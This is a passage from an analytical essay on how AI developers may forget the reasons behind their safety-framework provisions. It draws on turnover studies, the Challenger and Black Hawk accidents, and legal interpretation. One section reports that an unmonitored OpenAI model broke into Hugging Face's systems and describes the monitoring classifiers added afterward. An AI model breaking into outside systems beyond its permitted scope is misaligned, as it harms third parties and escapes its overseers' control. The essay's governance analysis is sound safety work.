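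David and Brachet found that over three months, a company kept about 77% of the past experience of paramedics who stayed but only 37% of the experience of those who left. At that rate, the company keeps 14% of a departed paramedic's experience after six months and 2% after a year. Their estimates were too unstable to show whether recruits' recent work was worth less than veterans'. When a complete beginner replaced an average paramedic, turnover accounted for about 62% of the total forgetting, and skill decay, the fading of abilities in people who stay, accounted for the other 38%.

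Paramedics also got about one second slower for each extra day since their last trauma call. This fits the laboratory results in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a 1989 paper by Charles Bailey. He taught people to assemble and take apart a mechanical device, then brought them back up to 114 days later. How much they forgot depended on how much they had learned and how much time had passed. Forgetting could be considerable for step-by-step procedures and negligible for continuous skills such as cycling.

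The ambulance records may also explain why turnover seemed harmless in the shipyards. When David and Brachet added companies' hiring and departure rates to their model and compared each area only with itself over time, the rates had almost no effect on performance. Two companies can have the same turnover rate when one has lost its most experienced paramedic and the other a beginner. For the same reason, an AI developer's knowledge of its safety framework depends far less on how many people leave in a year than on whether one of them chose the wording of a threshold.

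Good procedures can reduce the harm when people leave. Ton and Huckman's *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (2008) used 48 months of data from the stores of a large American retail chain. On average, higher turnover was associated with lower profit margins and worse customer service. Turnover did a lot of harm in stores that tolerated deviations from the chain's standard procedures, but no measurable harm where managers insisted on them. A safety team that follows its written procedures closely should also cope better when a colleague leaves.

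However, a shop assistant can shelve books correctly without knowing why the chain arranges them that way. A safety team that runs its tests correctly under new management is good evidence that the tests have survived, but very weak evidence that anyone remembers the reasons for them. Strict procedures may make the loss harder to notice, because nobody gets anything wrong until a case comes up that the procedures don't cover.

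### From shipyards to safety policies

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy 29 months after version 1.0. The table applies the main estimates to that interval, assuming the organization does nothing to refresh its knowledge.

| Setting | Researchers | Knowledge kept | Left after a year | Left after 29 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | Argote, Beckman and Epple | 75% a month | 3% | 0.02% |
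| Liberty ships, archive data | Thompson | 94% to 97% a month, possibly all | 48% to 69% or more | 17% to 41% or more |
| L-1011 airliner | Benkard | 96% a month | 61% | 31% |
| Ambulance companies | David and Brachet | 70% a quarter | 24% | 3% |
| Architecture and engineering | Boone, Ganeshan and Hicks | Practically all | Practically all | Practically all |

Anthropic would have had 31% of its original understanding left by February 2026 at the 96% rate, and 0.02% at the 75% rate. Neither figure is believable, because Anthropic could still explain the purpose of the 2023 policy that month.

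The assumption that nothing refreshed the stock of knowledge is clearly wrong. Anthropic revised its policy three times between the two versions and activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which must have made people discuss what the rules were for. In the model, q(t) was therefore well above zero.

A more serious problem is that the model measures skills that people use every day. Welders practise by building ships, and a yard that has lost skill finds out when the next ship takes too long. People need the reason for a rule only when somebody questions the rule or meets a case it doesn't clearly cover. That may happen once in three years, and until then nobody rehearses the reason and managers see no rise in costs to show that it has been forgotten. On this view, a reason could disappear faster than a skill, and with much less warning.

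On the other hand, reasons could last far longer than skills, provided somebody writes them down, as OpenAI did for the thresholds in its 2023 framework. A welder's skill takes months to pass on, but the reason for comparing models with the tools of 2021 takes one sentence to explain. If somebody writes that sentence where people will find it, it can outlast everyone on the team.

The model also doesn't account for false memories. Its stock of knowledge can shrink but can't become inaccurate, whereas a person who half remembers the reason for a rule may fill the gap with a plausible one and pass it on confidently. A team that had done this would look well informed to anyone who checked only whether its members could explain the rule.

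Organizations seem to retain what they learn from failure longer than what they learn from success. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found that organizations launching rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that what they learned from failures depreciated more slowly. OpenAI's staff will probably remember for years that several of the company's own models attacked Hugging Face, and so why its safety framework covers hacking. The reasons for the biological thresholds are easier to forget, because the drafters were guarding against an attack they had only imagined, and if the safeguards work there will be no incident to remember.

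A low λ isn't always bad, because some knowledge should be forgotten. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* distinguishes accidental from intentional forgetting, and de Holan and Phillips developed the idea in *Remembrance of Things Past?* (2004), a study of international business alliances. They also separated newly acquired knowledge from knowledge that is already part of how an organization works. The two distinctions, used together, apply quite well to safety frameworks.

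An organization can lose knowledge by accident, whether the knowledge is new, as when a drafter explains a threshold at a meeting and nobody records it, or established, as when a test that everyone once understood becomes a box to tick. It can also deliberately decline to take up a new idea, or discard an established one because it was wrong. In 2025, for example, OpenAI stopped scoring the risk that remained after safeguards because it had concluded that the method was flawed. A researcher estimating λ for OpenAI's framework would count that as a loss, although the company probably understood the problem better than before.

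Even so, a change that looks like healthy unlearning can also discard useful knowledge. The abandoned score was part of the rule on when OpenAI could resume work on a Critical model, so when the company removed the method, it still needed to remember the method's purpose.

The University of Illinois described a study with a lower estimate of how much improvements erode, based on more than 2,700 quality-improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer. Forgetting affected 16% of the gains from repetition and 13% of the gains from deliberate improvement projects. A safety framework is more like a deliberate project, so the 13% is perhaps the closer comparison. But the study measured whether suppliers kept doing something well, which they can do for years without anyone remembering the original fault.

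### The chance that nobody is left

For the reason behind a rule, it makes more sense to count people than units of production. Suppose that a certain number of employees know why a provision exists, that nobody has written the reason down, and that each of them has the same chance of leaving in any year. If s is the share of staff who stay each year, the chance that everyone who knew has gone after n years is:

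(1 − sⁿ)ᵐ

If 20% of staff leave each year, 51% of the original staff remain after three years, so any one person has a 49% chance of having left. If two people knew the reason for a provision, the chance that both have gone is 0.49 × 0.49, or about 24%. If six people knew, it is about 1.4%.

Telling four more people therefore cuts the risk by a factor of about seventeen. Explaining a threshold to four colleagues takes an afternoon, so this would be one of the easiest safety measures available to a developer. But the calculation assumes they understand the explanation and remember it correctly for three years.

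Figures for turnover at AI developers are scarce, and nobody outside the companies seems to have measured it for the people who write safety frameworks. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, estimated in its 2025 report on the technology job market that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. At a constant rate of departure, this implies that roughly 11% of recruits left Anthropic each year and 18% left OpenAI. The estimates come from an investor, cover every kind of employee, and are more than a year old, but they suggest that annual turnover of 20% is a reasonable assumption for OpenAI and a pessimistic one for Anthropic.

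| Yearly departures | Chance that nobody is left after three years, if two knew | If six knew |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, each person leaving independently | 24% | 1.4% |
| 18% (OpenAI, from SignalFire's estimate) | 20% | 0.8% |
| 11% (Anthropic, from SignalFire's estimate) | 8% | 0.05% |
| 20%, including a 5% yearly chance that the whole group goes at once | 28% | 15% |

Colleagues often leave together, perhaps because they fall out with the same boss or follow a friend to a new company. The last row allows for this. The average person is still 20% likely to leave in a given year, but the whole group leaves at once every twenty years on average. With six people, the risk rises from 1.4% to 15%, and nearly all of it comes from the mass departure. Adding a seventh or eighth person to the same team would therefore hardly help, and it would be much better to tell somebody in a different department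 or a trusted outsider.

Mass departures are a realistic worry at AI companies. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist who covers AI, recounted in April 2025 how OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, the month both of the team's leaders left. The team had worked on controlling AI smarter than humans. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who led the team working on readiness for artificial general intelligence, resigned, and OpenAI split his team among other departments.

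Another weakness of the calculation is that it counts people as available until they leave the company. An employee who moves to another team is easy to reach but may never hear that anyone is discussing the old rule. At OpenAI, most of the known leadership changes in preparedness work have been internal moves.

### Who has led preparedness at OpenAI

OpenAI's preparedness team tracked catastrophic risks from the company's models. Its first head, MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, was in charge when OpenAI published the first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In July 2024 the company moved him to work on AI reasoning, without a public announcement. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan began running the team day to day.

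Candela led preparedness for about eight months, then gave up management around the end of March 2025 to do hands-on work on healthcare uses of AI as a self-described intern. OpenAI published the framework's second version about three weeks later, the day after Candela made the move public. By then, the first two heads of preparedness were both doing other work.

Still, that handover probably preserved a good deal of knowledge, because OpenAI could consult people who had been there in 2023. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had been "really closely involved" in preparing the new version. OpenAI had also brought decisions about safeguards under its Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal had chaired for about two months. Agarwal had worked at OpenAI for five years, so was there when the company wrote the original framework, but may not have helped write it.

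The chair of OpenAI's advisory group rotates every year, which a company spokesperson said was meant to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with fresh perspectives. Unlike a surprise resignation, a fixed term gives the outgoing chair time to prepare for the handover. But it also guarantees that the person with the most practice in applying the framework stops doing so after twelve months. A chair who serves for a single year might never have to apply the Critical threshold.

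Roles can change quickly even when a company keeps most of its staff. For example, the original members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board, included five senior technical staff in May 2024. By April 2025 only two of them, the head of security and the chief scientist, had the same or similar jobs. John Schulman and Lilian Weng had left OpenAI, and Mądry had changed roles.

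If 60% of people left such roles every year, the chance that none of six original members was still in place after three years would be about 67%. Five people are too few to establish a rate, and 2024 was an unusually turbulent year at OpenAI. But the estimate rises from 1.4% to 67% when one counts people who have left the job rather than people who have left the company.

Knowledge can also fail to spread among people who stay. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures had been "very siloed", and added, "I could never really tell what we had promised". This is one anonymous person's experience, but if it was common, some of OpenAI's staff never knew what the commitments were.

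OpenAI hired its next head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic in February 2026, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Scandinaro arrived more than two years after the first framework and had to learn the reasons behind it from other people or from the text. Experience at a rival may have helped with the general logic of thresholds. But, as with the pizza stores, knowledge doesn't transfer easily between different owners, even when they sell much the same thing.

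Scandinaro ran preparedness for about five months. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and gave its work to senior staff on existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for hacking. Nobody appears to have lost their job. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left in July, as OpenAI was folding its safety work back into research.

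OpenAI disputes the report. A spokesperson told TNW that the company had not disbanded the team, and that the leaders of research on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. TNW replied that the Financial Times had described much the same division of responsibilities and hadn't withdrawn its story, but admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. In both accounts, specialists now lead separate areas of risk, and the accounts differ mainly on whether those specialists still count as a team.

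How work is divided matters more for institutional memory than what a team is called. A biologist who moves to another team can still remember which step in making a weapon defeats most amateurs, and works closer to the engineers who need to know. TNW acknowledges that a central risk team can become a place where warnings get filed and ignored. Spreading the knowledge across teams should also make it less likely that a single quarrel or reorganization removes everyone who has it.

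The reasons behind provisions that apply across the framework are more at risk of being lost, because they belong to no particular specialist. They include why every category uses the same definition of severe harm and why OpenAI stopped scoring the risk left over after safeguards. Under the new arrangement, Jain and the advisory group are presumably responsible for these reasons, and whether they survive depends on what Heidecke, Scandinaro and the earlier heads passed on.

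OpenAI's behaviour immediately afterwards is some evidence that the changes did no great damage. Within days of the reported split, it was treating its Astra model as possibly Critical and had paused some of the work on it, which it would not have done if its staff had forgotten the framework altogether. But the threshold was written in the framework, so the episode is a better test of whether staff knew the rule than of whether they knew the reasons for it.

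In the 32 months between publishing its first framework and announcing a rewrite, OpenAI had at least three heads of preparedness, none of whom served a full year. Anthropic's changes were gentler, at least early on. Jared Kaplan succeeded Sam McCandlish as its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, and both were cofounders of the company. A cofounder has probably heard most of the original arguments and can easily ask a fellow founder about the rest.

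OpenAI can also ask its former heads of preparedness about the intent behind a provision while they remain at the company, but someone has to realise there is something to ask. Nuclear operators try to prepare for the loss of experts by rating, for each job, how soon the person is likely to leave and how hard they would be to replace. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a similar list of who knows the reason for each threshold.

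## How daily practice drifts away from the written rule

People can stop following a rule even while everyone who wrote it still works at the organization. A rule never fits the job exactly, so staff find a workaround, and after a few years new colleagues learn the workaround instead of the rule. Researchers who study accidents have explained this process in several ways, and they disagree about how much forgetting contributes to it.

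### Practical drift over northern Iraq

In 1991 the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft from flying over northern Iraq, to protect the Kurds who lived there. On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters patrolling this zone shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board.

The operation had rules that should have prevented this. According to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the F-15s had to enter the zone first and search it for hostile aircraft. Pilots who met an unidentified aircraft had to report it to a commander aboard an AWACS, a radar plane that controlled air traffic.

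On the day, the Black Hawks were already in the zone when the F-15s came to clear it. The AWACS crew knew about them, but the fighter pilots didn't. The pilots twice told the crew that they couldn't identify what they had found, but nobody mentioned the helicopters. Each pilot then flew past once, probably too fast and too far away to see the markings, and the leader took the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters. Neither pilot reported to the commander.

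Scott Snook, an Army officer and organizational researcher who had been a victim of friendly fire himself, tried to explain the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He called the underlying process practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

His theory starts from how closely the parts of an organization depend on each other. When they are tightly coupled, there is no slack, and what one unit does immediately affects another. When they are loosely coupled, a unit can do things its own way for months without anyone elsewhere noticing. Snook also separates acting by the rules from acting by the needs of the task. ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, an article in a trade magazine for safety managers, sets out the four states that result:

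| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| People act by the rules | Engineered (unstable) | Designed (stable) |
| People act by the task | Applied (stable) | Failed (unstable) |

An organization starts in the Designed state. Planners assume that every unit will affect every other and write rules for the worst case, partly because nobody wants their procedure blamed for an accident.

Then the work begins, and the worst case doesn't happen. In the Engineered state, people still follow the strict rules, but they notice that the rules take effort and that skipping one has no consequences. They ask colleagues for advice instead of opening the manual, which becomes harder to defend with each day that passes without an incident.

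This leads to the Applied state, which can last for years because the local habits suit the daily work. Each group follows its own habits but assumes that the other groups still follow the original rules. Eventually a rare event makes the groups depend on each other again. The organization is then in the Failed state, in which everyone acts on an assumption that has long been false.

In Iraq, the Army flew helicopters to Kurdish villages while the Air Force flew patrols, and accident investigators concluded that the operation had failed to integrate the two. A representative of the investigators told GAO that reporting to the commander "may not have been common practice" among fighter pilots. None of this caused visible harm until Air Force F-15s shot down Army Black Hawks.

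After the Black Hawk accident, headquarters in Europe sent out rules "several inches thick" to make sure that nothing like it happened again (Snook, quoted in Dekker 2003, *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*). Snook thought this sort of response helps cause the next accident, because the tighter the rules, the further practice can drift from them. A more modest correction was to list the Black Hawks' flight times in the daily flying orders. This gave aircrews information they had lacked, so it didn't depend on anyone's discipline.

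Forgetting explains only part of the shootdown. Crews served in the operation on temporary assignments, so they had little time to learn its customs, and the investigators partly blamed the AWACS crew's mistakes on ignorance of the guidance. But the investigators had evidence that the F-15 pilots knew the rule about reporting to the commander. The rule failed even though a recent incident had shown the reason for it. About a week before the shootdown, the director of operations had reminded fighter pilots of the rule after some F-15 pilots initially ignored a commander's order to break off their pursuit of an Iraqi aircraft, which the commander feared was leading them into a trap.

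In Snook's theory, forgotten intent matters only when people lose sight of who else relies on the rule. A pilot may remember that he ought to report an unknown aircraft without realizing that the report might be the only thing protecting an Army helicopter. Leveson, Allen and Storey attributed the same shootdown to inadequate control over safety at each level of the organization. On that view, why the pilots' practice had drifted matters less than why nobody above them had noticed.

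### How the Challenger's engineers got used to a warning

People skipped rules in the shootdown, but rule-breaking was not the main problem in the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart on 28 January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that the engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures. She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which a group comes to accept as normal what its own rules once treated as a warning.

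Each of the shuttle's booster rockets consisted of segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. The designers expected that hot gas would never reach the rings.

1. **Anomaly.** After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eaten into one of the rings.
2. **Local justification.** They investigated, ran tests and calculated that a ring could lose a good deal more rubber and still seal. If it failed, there was a second ring behind it.
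3. **New baseline.** NASA accepted some erosion as a tolerable risk, so the next damaged ring was within experience and no longer a surprise.
4. **Repetition.** In 1985 gas got past a primary ring and, on another flight, damaged the backup. Engineers analysed the new damage, found reasons to accept it, and the shuttle kept flying.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching Challenger in the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. By then the engineers had to prove that the booster joint was unsafe, although under the original design any erosion would have been a reason to stop.

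The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, criticised NASA's argument that an O-ring had a safety factor of three because it had eroded only a third of the way to failure. Feynman pointed out that the designers had not meant the ring to erode at all, so the damage showed that they didn't understand the joint, and the factor of three was not a real safety margin.

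Practice can drift from a written rule even when nobody leaves or forgets anything. NASA's staff knew what the design had called for and recorded their reasons for each departure. But the people approving a flight compared its damage with earlier damage, and gradually stopped caring how far it was from the original design. Turnover makes the drift worse. An engineer who joined in 1985 and read the paperwork would have found an accepted amount of erosion, supported by calculations, and could easily have thought the designers had allowed it. Records that explain each departure can therefore still pass on the drift, unless they also include the original expectation.

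### The pull towards the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, was more interested in the pressures on people who work under rules than in the particular rules. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The organization goes bankrupt beyond the first, staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third, the boundary of acceptable performance.

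Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for easier methods to avoid exhaustion. Both pressures push daily practice towards the third boundary, where accidents happen. Meanwhile people keep trying small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Each variation is harmless on its own, but under steady pressure the variations move practice closer to an accident. A safety campaign counters this drift only while it continues.

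Backup safeguards can hide drift from the written rule. If a plant has four independent defences and someone neglects one, nothing happens, so nobody learns that only three remain. Whether it is safe to neglect the next one depends on what people in other departments have already done. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The shipyard had added weight, truck companies had overloaded their vehicles, and the operator had moved the ship to a port where the crew had to dock differently. Each decision made sense to the people who made it, but nobody saw all of them together.

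*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation of this theory in which the drift appeared under a variety of scenarios. This is good evidence that the theory is coherent, but it doesn't show how often real organizations drift this way.

In Rasmussen's model, pressure alone can make practice migrate toward the boundary of safe operation, and forgetting where that boundary is makes the migration harder to stop. People who know where it is can at least resist when they get close, so Rasmussen's main advice was to make the boundary visible. He doubted that a wider margin would work, because people adapt by using it up.

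In some industries, people can learn the limits of safe work from experience, as a builder quickly does after seeing colleagues fall from ladders. Nuclear plants have to avoid accidents that may never have happened before, so their operators depend on the designers' predictions. Rasmussen concluded that designers had to state the assumptions behind those predictions, because once regulators accept a plant on that basis, the assumptions become conditions for running it safely. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, he also called for better communication of these conditions to the plant's operators.

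AI developers cannot use past accidents to locate the boundary of safe practice, because the catastrophes their safety frameworks address have not happened. No one has used a chatbot to kill thousands of people with a pathogen, for example. If a developer's staff forget what the drafters assumed about novices, jailbreaks and the time between tests, they have very little other way to judge how close they are to that boundary.

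### Anthropic's first year under its own policy

The placeholder tasks and the sixfold scaling buffer were two of the four gaps that Anthropic admitted in its October 2024 review. The full list shows how the company closed each one:

| What happened | What the provision guarded against | How Anthropic closed the gap |
|---|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | Models getting more capable between tests | Changed the rule: six months instead of three, with a clearer definition |
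| It replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy | Unannounced changes to the tests | Changed the rule: removed the ambiguity about whether this needs an update |
| Some tests lacked basic elicitation methods | Tests that understate what a model can do | Changed its practice: now tracks such gaps systematically |
| Tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold scaling buffer | Models crossing a threshold before the next test | Changed the rule: noted that it couldn't make confident predictions of this kind |

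Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The missing methods included two that a determined attacker would use: best-of-N, in which testers let the model try several times and take the best answer, and chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to reason step by step.

Anthropic changed its practice in one case and the rule in three. It concluded from the review that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. The call for flexibility is a little worrying in light of Vaughan's work, because when a company closes a gap by editing the rule, the gap disappears from the next review even though the point at which a model becomes dangerous hasn't changed.

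Still, this was very different from what happened at NASA or over Iraq, because Anthropic noticed the gaps within a year, published them and gave reasons for the changes. It judged that all four gaps posed minimal risk, and no one has shown otherwise.

However, staff can only list departures from the rule that they still recognise as departures. If a whole team had come to believe that its habit was the rule, its own review would not find the departure. Four small gaps could mean that practice had hardly drifted, or that it had drifted further in ways staff no longer noticed.

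### From three months to six

The testing interval is the clearest of these changes because both versions and the reasons for them are public. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an October 2024 critique, puts the old and new wording side by side. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It also promised tests every three months "to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements", since even a finished model can become more capable when people train it further or give it better tools.

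Anthropic explained that the three-month schedule had made teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. This is sensible, and a thorough test that is late may be worth more than a punctual one that misses what the model can do. But this reason concerns the quality of the tests, and the old interval was about how much could change between them. After missing the deadline by three days, Anthropic extended the interval by about three months. The critic thought six months was fine for the time being, but expected to become uncomfortable with it once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster.

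Figures in Anthropic's new policy allow a rough check on how much progress the longer interval permitted. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after a model's main training were equivalent to a threefold increase in compute per year, or about 1.3 times in three months and 1.7 times in six. In the same estimate, it multiplied these gains by the gains from larger and more efficient training runs.

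A model just short of both triggers has nearly four times the effective compute of the last one tested, plus nearly a full interval of later improvements. It could be about 5.3 times ahead with a three-month interval (4 × 1.32) or about 6.9 times ahead with a six-month interval (4 × 1.73). The old safety buffer was sixfold, so only the three-month interval fits inside it.

The drafters may have chosen the old numbers to fit together, or it may be a coincidence. The 2023 policy may also have counted some later improvements towards the fourfold trigger, which would make the calculation wrong. And Anthropic had just admitted that it couldn't measure the buffer, so perhaps there was no precise margin left to protect. But if the numbers were meant to fit together, somebody who changed the interval for good reasons could have made the buffer inadequate without changing its size. The people most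 likely to notice would be those who remembered why the buffer was sixfold.

The new wording had its own ambiguity. Under it, Anthropic would "routinely" check whether six months had passed since the last comprehensive tests and, if so, run them again. The critic pointed out that checks at five and a half months and seven and a half months would satisfy this wording, even though the tests would then run more than six months after the last ones. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update was puzzled by the complaint because they understood the policy to require tests at least every six months. Another reader thought the change was meant to specify when tests start, because the old rule seemed to require teams to finish within three months without knowing how long the tests would take. The employee's understanding was probably what Anthropic intended, but someone reading the text years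 later wouldn't have this conversation to go by.

The placeholder tasks caused a more serious argument over whether Anthropic had turned a limit into a warning. Under the 2023 policy, a model reached ASL-3 for autonomy if it could do more than half of a set of tasks. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus, it used five tasks and called the pass mark a "yellow line", its term for a warning level below the real threshold. That looked like normalization in progress, and the critic at first accused Anthropic of misdescribing its own policy.

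The critic withdrew the accusation after other readers went through the text. The 2023 threshold had covered the whole class of two-to-eight-hour tasks, and the five tasks were only a sample, so it was not clear that Anthropic had changed the policy.

However, one of these readers doubted that the five tasks gave good warning. A model that can do exactly half of all such tasks would pass two or fewer of the five half the time, and the test would then miss it. Anthropic's scoring may have made up for this, because a model needed to succeed only once in ten tries to pass a task.

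The same critique objects to Anthropic's claim that weak elicitation had probably not hidden much. In its earlier report on Claude 3, the company had written that it expected it had "substantially under-elicited capabilities". The employee replied that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the model was far enough below the thresholds for this not to matter. That was probably true in 2024, but NASA's engineers justified eroded O-rings in a similar way, and the argument gets weaker as models approach the thresholds. Unlike NASA, Anthropic treated the gap as something to fix.

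### The model that OpenAI wasn't monitoring

A comparable case at another developer became public in August 2026, when OpenAI explained how one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model during the test. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

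OpenAI then required monitoring during reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Small classifiers monitor the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI therefore tightened both its practice and its rule, whereas Anthropic had mostly loosened or clarified its rules. The difference isn't surprising, since OpenAI was responding to a break-in and Anthropic to a missed deadline.

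It's doubtful that this was drift, which requires a written rule that people have moved away from. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that it had required monitoring for that test, and it may just have made a bad estimate. But the episode fits Rasmussen's point about hidden defences quite well. While a sandbox holds, running a model without monitoring has no visible consequences, and each uneventful test makes monitoring look less necessary.

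Practice may well drift away from the new rule. Constantin estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% more computing, so every team that trains a model will have a reason to ask for an exemption. People who remember the break-in will know why the answer should usually be no, but someone who joins in 2029 may mainly see a lot of computing used for alarms that rarely go off.

### When departing from the rule is good judgment

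The biggest weakness of all three theories of drift is that they come largely from studying disasters. An investigator who works backwards from a crash will find broken rules, but Dekker argues that people often depart from procedure just as much before safe outcomes. If so, finding broken rules does little to explain the accident.

He also points out that work often depends on these departures. Airlines expect mechanics to prepare an aircraft for its next flight within half an hour, sometimes without the right tools or parts. The mechanics improvise, and their colleagues admire them for it. Staff can disrupt their employer without going on strike just by following every rule. Aircraft carriers have an excellent safety record even though crews learned to handle new kinds of aircraft with no books to guide them.

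Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, generalizes the argument in *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014). He thinks that success and failure both come from people constantly adjusting to conditions that no rule-writer foresaw. Observers describe an adjustment as skill or as a violation depending on whether it works. Snook seems to have had a similar doubt. He called a section of his last chapter "On Practical Drift: Or Is It Sailing?", which suggests that people who depart from a rule, like sailors who leave a planned route, may have a good reason.

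*Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two opposing views. One is that experts write rules as fixed limits and managers should suppress violations. The other is that the people doing the work are the experts, and competence largely consists of adapting rules to real situations. Hale and Borys draw on both views to propose that organizations continually monitor and adapt their rules. Lofquist, Dyson and Trønnes, who studied safety rules in the Norwegian oil and gas industry, quote Hale and Borys's blunter advice to "stop bitching about the gap" and start closing it.

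By this standard, Anthropic's 2024 review is close to a model of good practice. The company found where the rules didn't fit the work, looked into why, and rewrote them. A critic who describes the six-month interval as drift has to explain how it differs from a company learning that its first guess was wrong.

Drift can be hard to tell from a reasonable trade-off even in hindsight, and harder still as it happens. Krasnovsky (2026) warns in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* that standard anomaly detection methods for software systems can fail to distinguish safe trade-offs from accumulating risk. A safety team that shifts effort from testing biology to testing hacking might be neglecting biology or responding sensibly to a model that is much better at hacking.

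Defenders of the drift theories can accept most of this but argue that adaptation is safe only when the person adapting knows what the rule protected. The firefighters who died in the 1949 Mann Gulch fire were those who obeyed their organization's instruction to carry their tools everywhere. A firefighter who understands that the tools are for fighting a fire can see that they are no help in an escape. A clerk who updated OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology without knowing the reason for the date would also be adapting to changed circumstances, but the update would defeat the rule's purpose.

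Dekker himself comes close to accepting this reply. He thinks organizations should train people to judge when to depart from a procedure, and he counts awareness of the task's larger goals and constraints as part of that judgment. Without a record of what a provision was for, AI developers can't teach that skill to people who arrive after the drafters have left.

I find the reply convincing as far as it goes, but knowing a rule's purpose isn't enough. The F-15 pilots had good reason to know why they should report unknown aircraft, and Thiokol's engineers knew what an O-ring was for. Sometimes people know the purpose but lack the facts. When a Swissair flight caught fire near Halifax in 1998, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly, while the captain insisted on working through the checklists. Both wanted to save the aircraft, but neither could tell how bad the fire was, and all 229 people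 on board died. OpenAI's failure to monitor its model looks like this kind of mistake.

People who know a rule's purpose can also use it to justify one exception after another, especially when the company would benefit from finding its model below a threshold. Each exception may be reasonable compared with the last. Anthropic's Risk Reports are slightly exposed to this because each one is only required to compare practice with the previous report, so a long series of small changes could pass every time. Anthropic could guard against this by also comparing its practice, perhaps once a year, with its practice when it first switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

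## Reading an unclear provision by its words or by its purpose

A safety team has to decide what a provision requires before it can check its practice against it, and the wording often leaves that open. Lawyers have two main ways of interpreting unclear wording. A textual reading gives a provision the meaning its words would convey to a competent reader, while a purposive reading gives it the meaning that best serves its aim. A purposive reading depends on knowing the aim, so a company that forgets why it wrote a provision must either give up that method or rely on a guess about the purpose.

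### No vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example, a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it's less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. A judge can apply the rule directly in the core, but in the penumbra has to decide what the rule ought to cover, usually by thinking about its aims.

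Lon Fuller, an American law professor, replied the same year in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*. He asked what Hart would do if local patriots wanted to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but few people would think the rule was meant to cover monuments.

Fuller also imagined a rule that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a late train. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger has slept, but the rule is aimed at the other man. Fuller thought judges couldn't apply even plain words sensibly without asking what they were meant to achieve.

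Hart later conceded, in the introduction to a 1983 collection of his essays, that the obvious or agreed purpose of a rule can help determine what its words mean. Anybody can guess that the park rule exists to keep the park quiet and safe, but it's much harder to guess why an AI developer left one kind of thief off a list.

Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, who taught at Harvard, set out a procedure for finding a law's purpose in *The Legal Process*, teaching materials that circulated from 1958. They told judges to decide what purpose "ought to be attributed" to a law, then to carry out that purpose without giving the words a meaning they will not bear. Unless the evidence clearly pointed the other way, judges were to assume that legislators were reasonable people pursuing reasonable purposes. A judge can follow these instructions without finding out what any legislator wanted, so successors can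 use the same method when they don't know what a provision's drafters intended.

In *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997), US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia argued against interpreting laws by the legislature's intent. He held that a legislature binds people only by what it enacts, and compared government by unexpressed intent to the emperor Nero's supposed trick of posting his edicts too high up for people to read.

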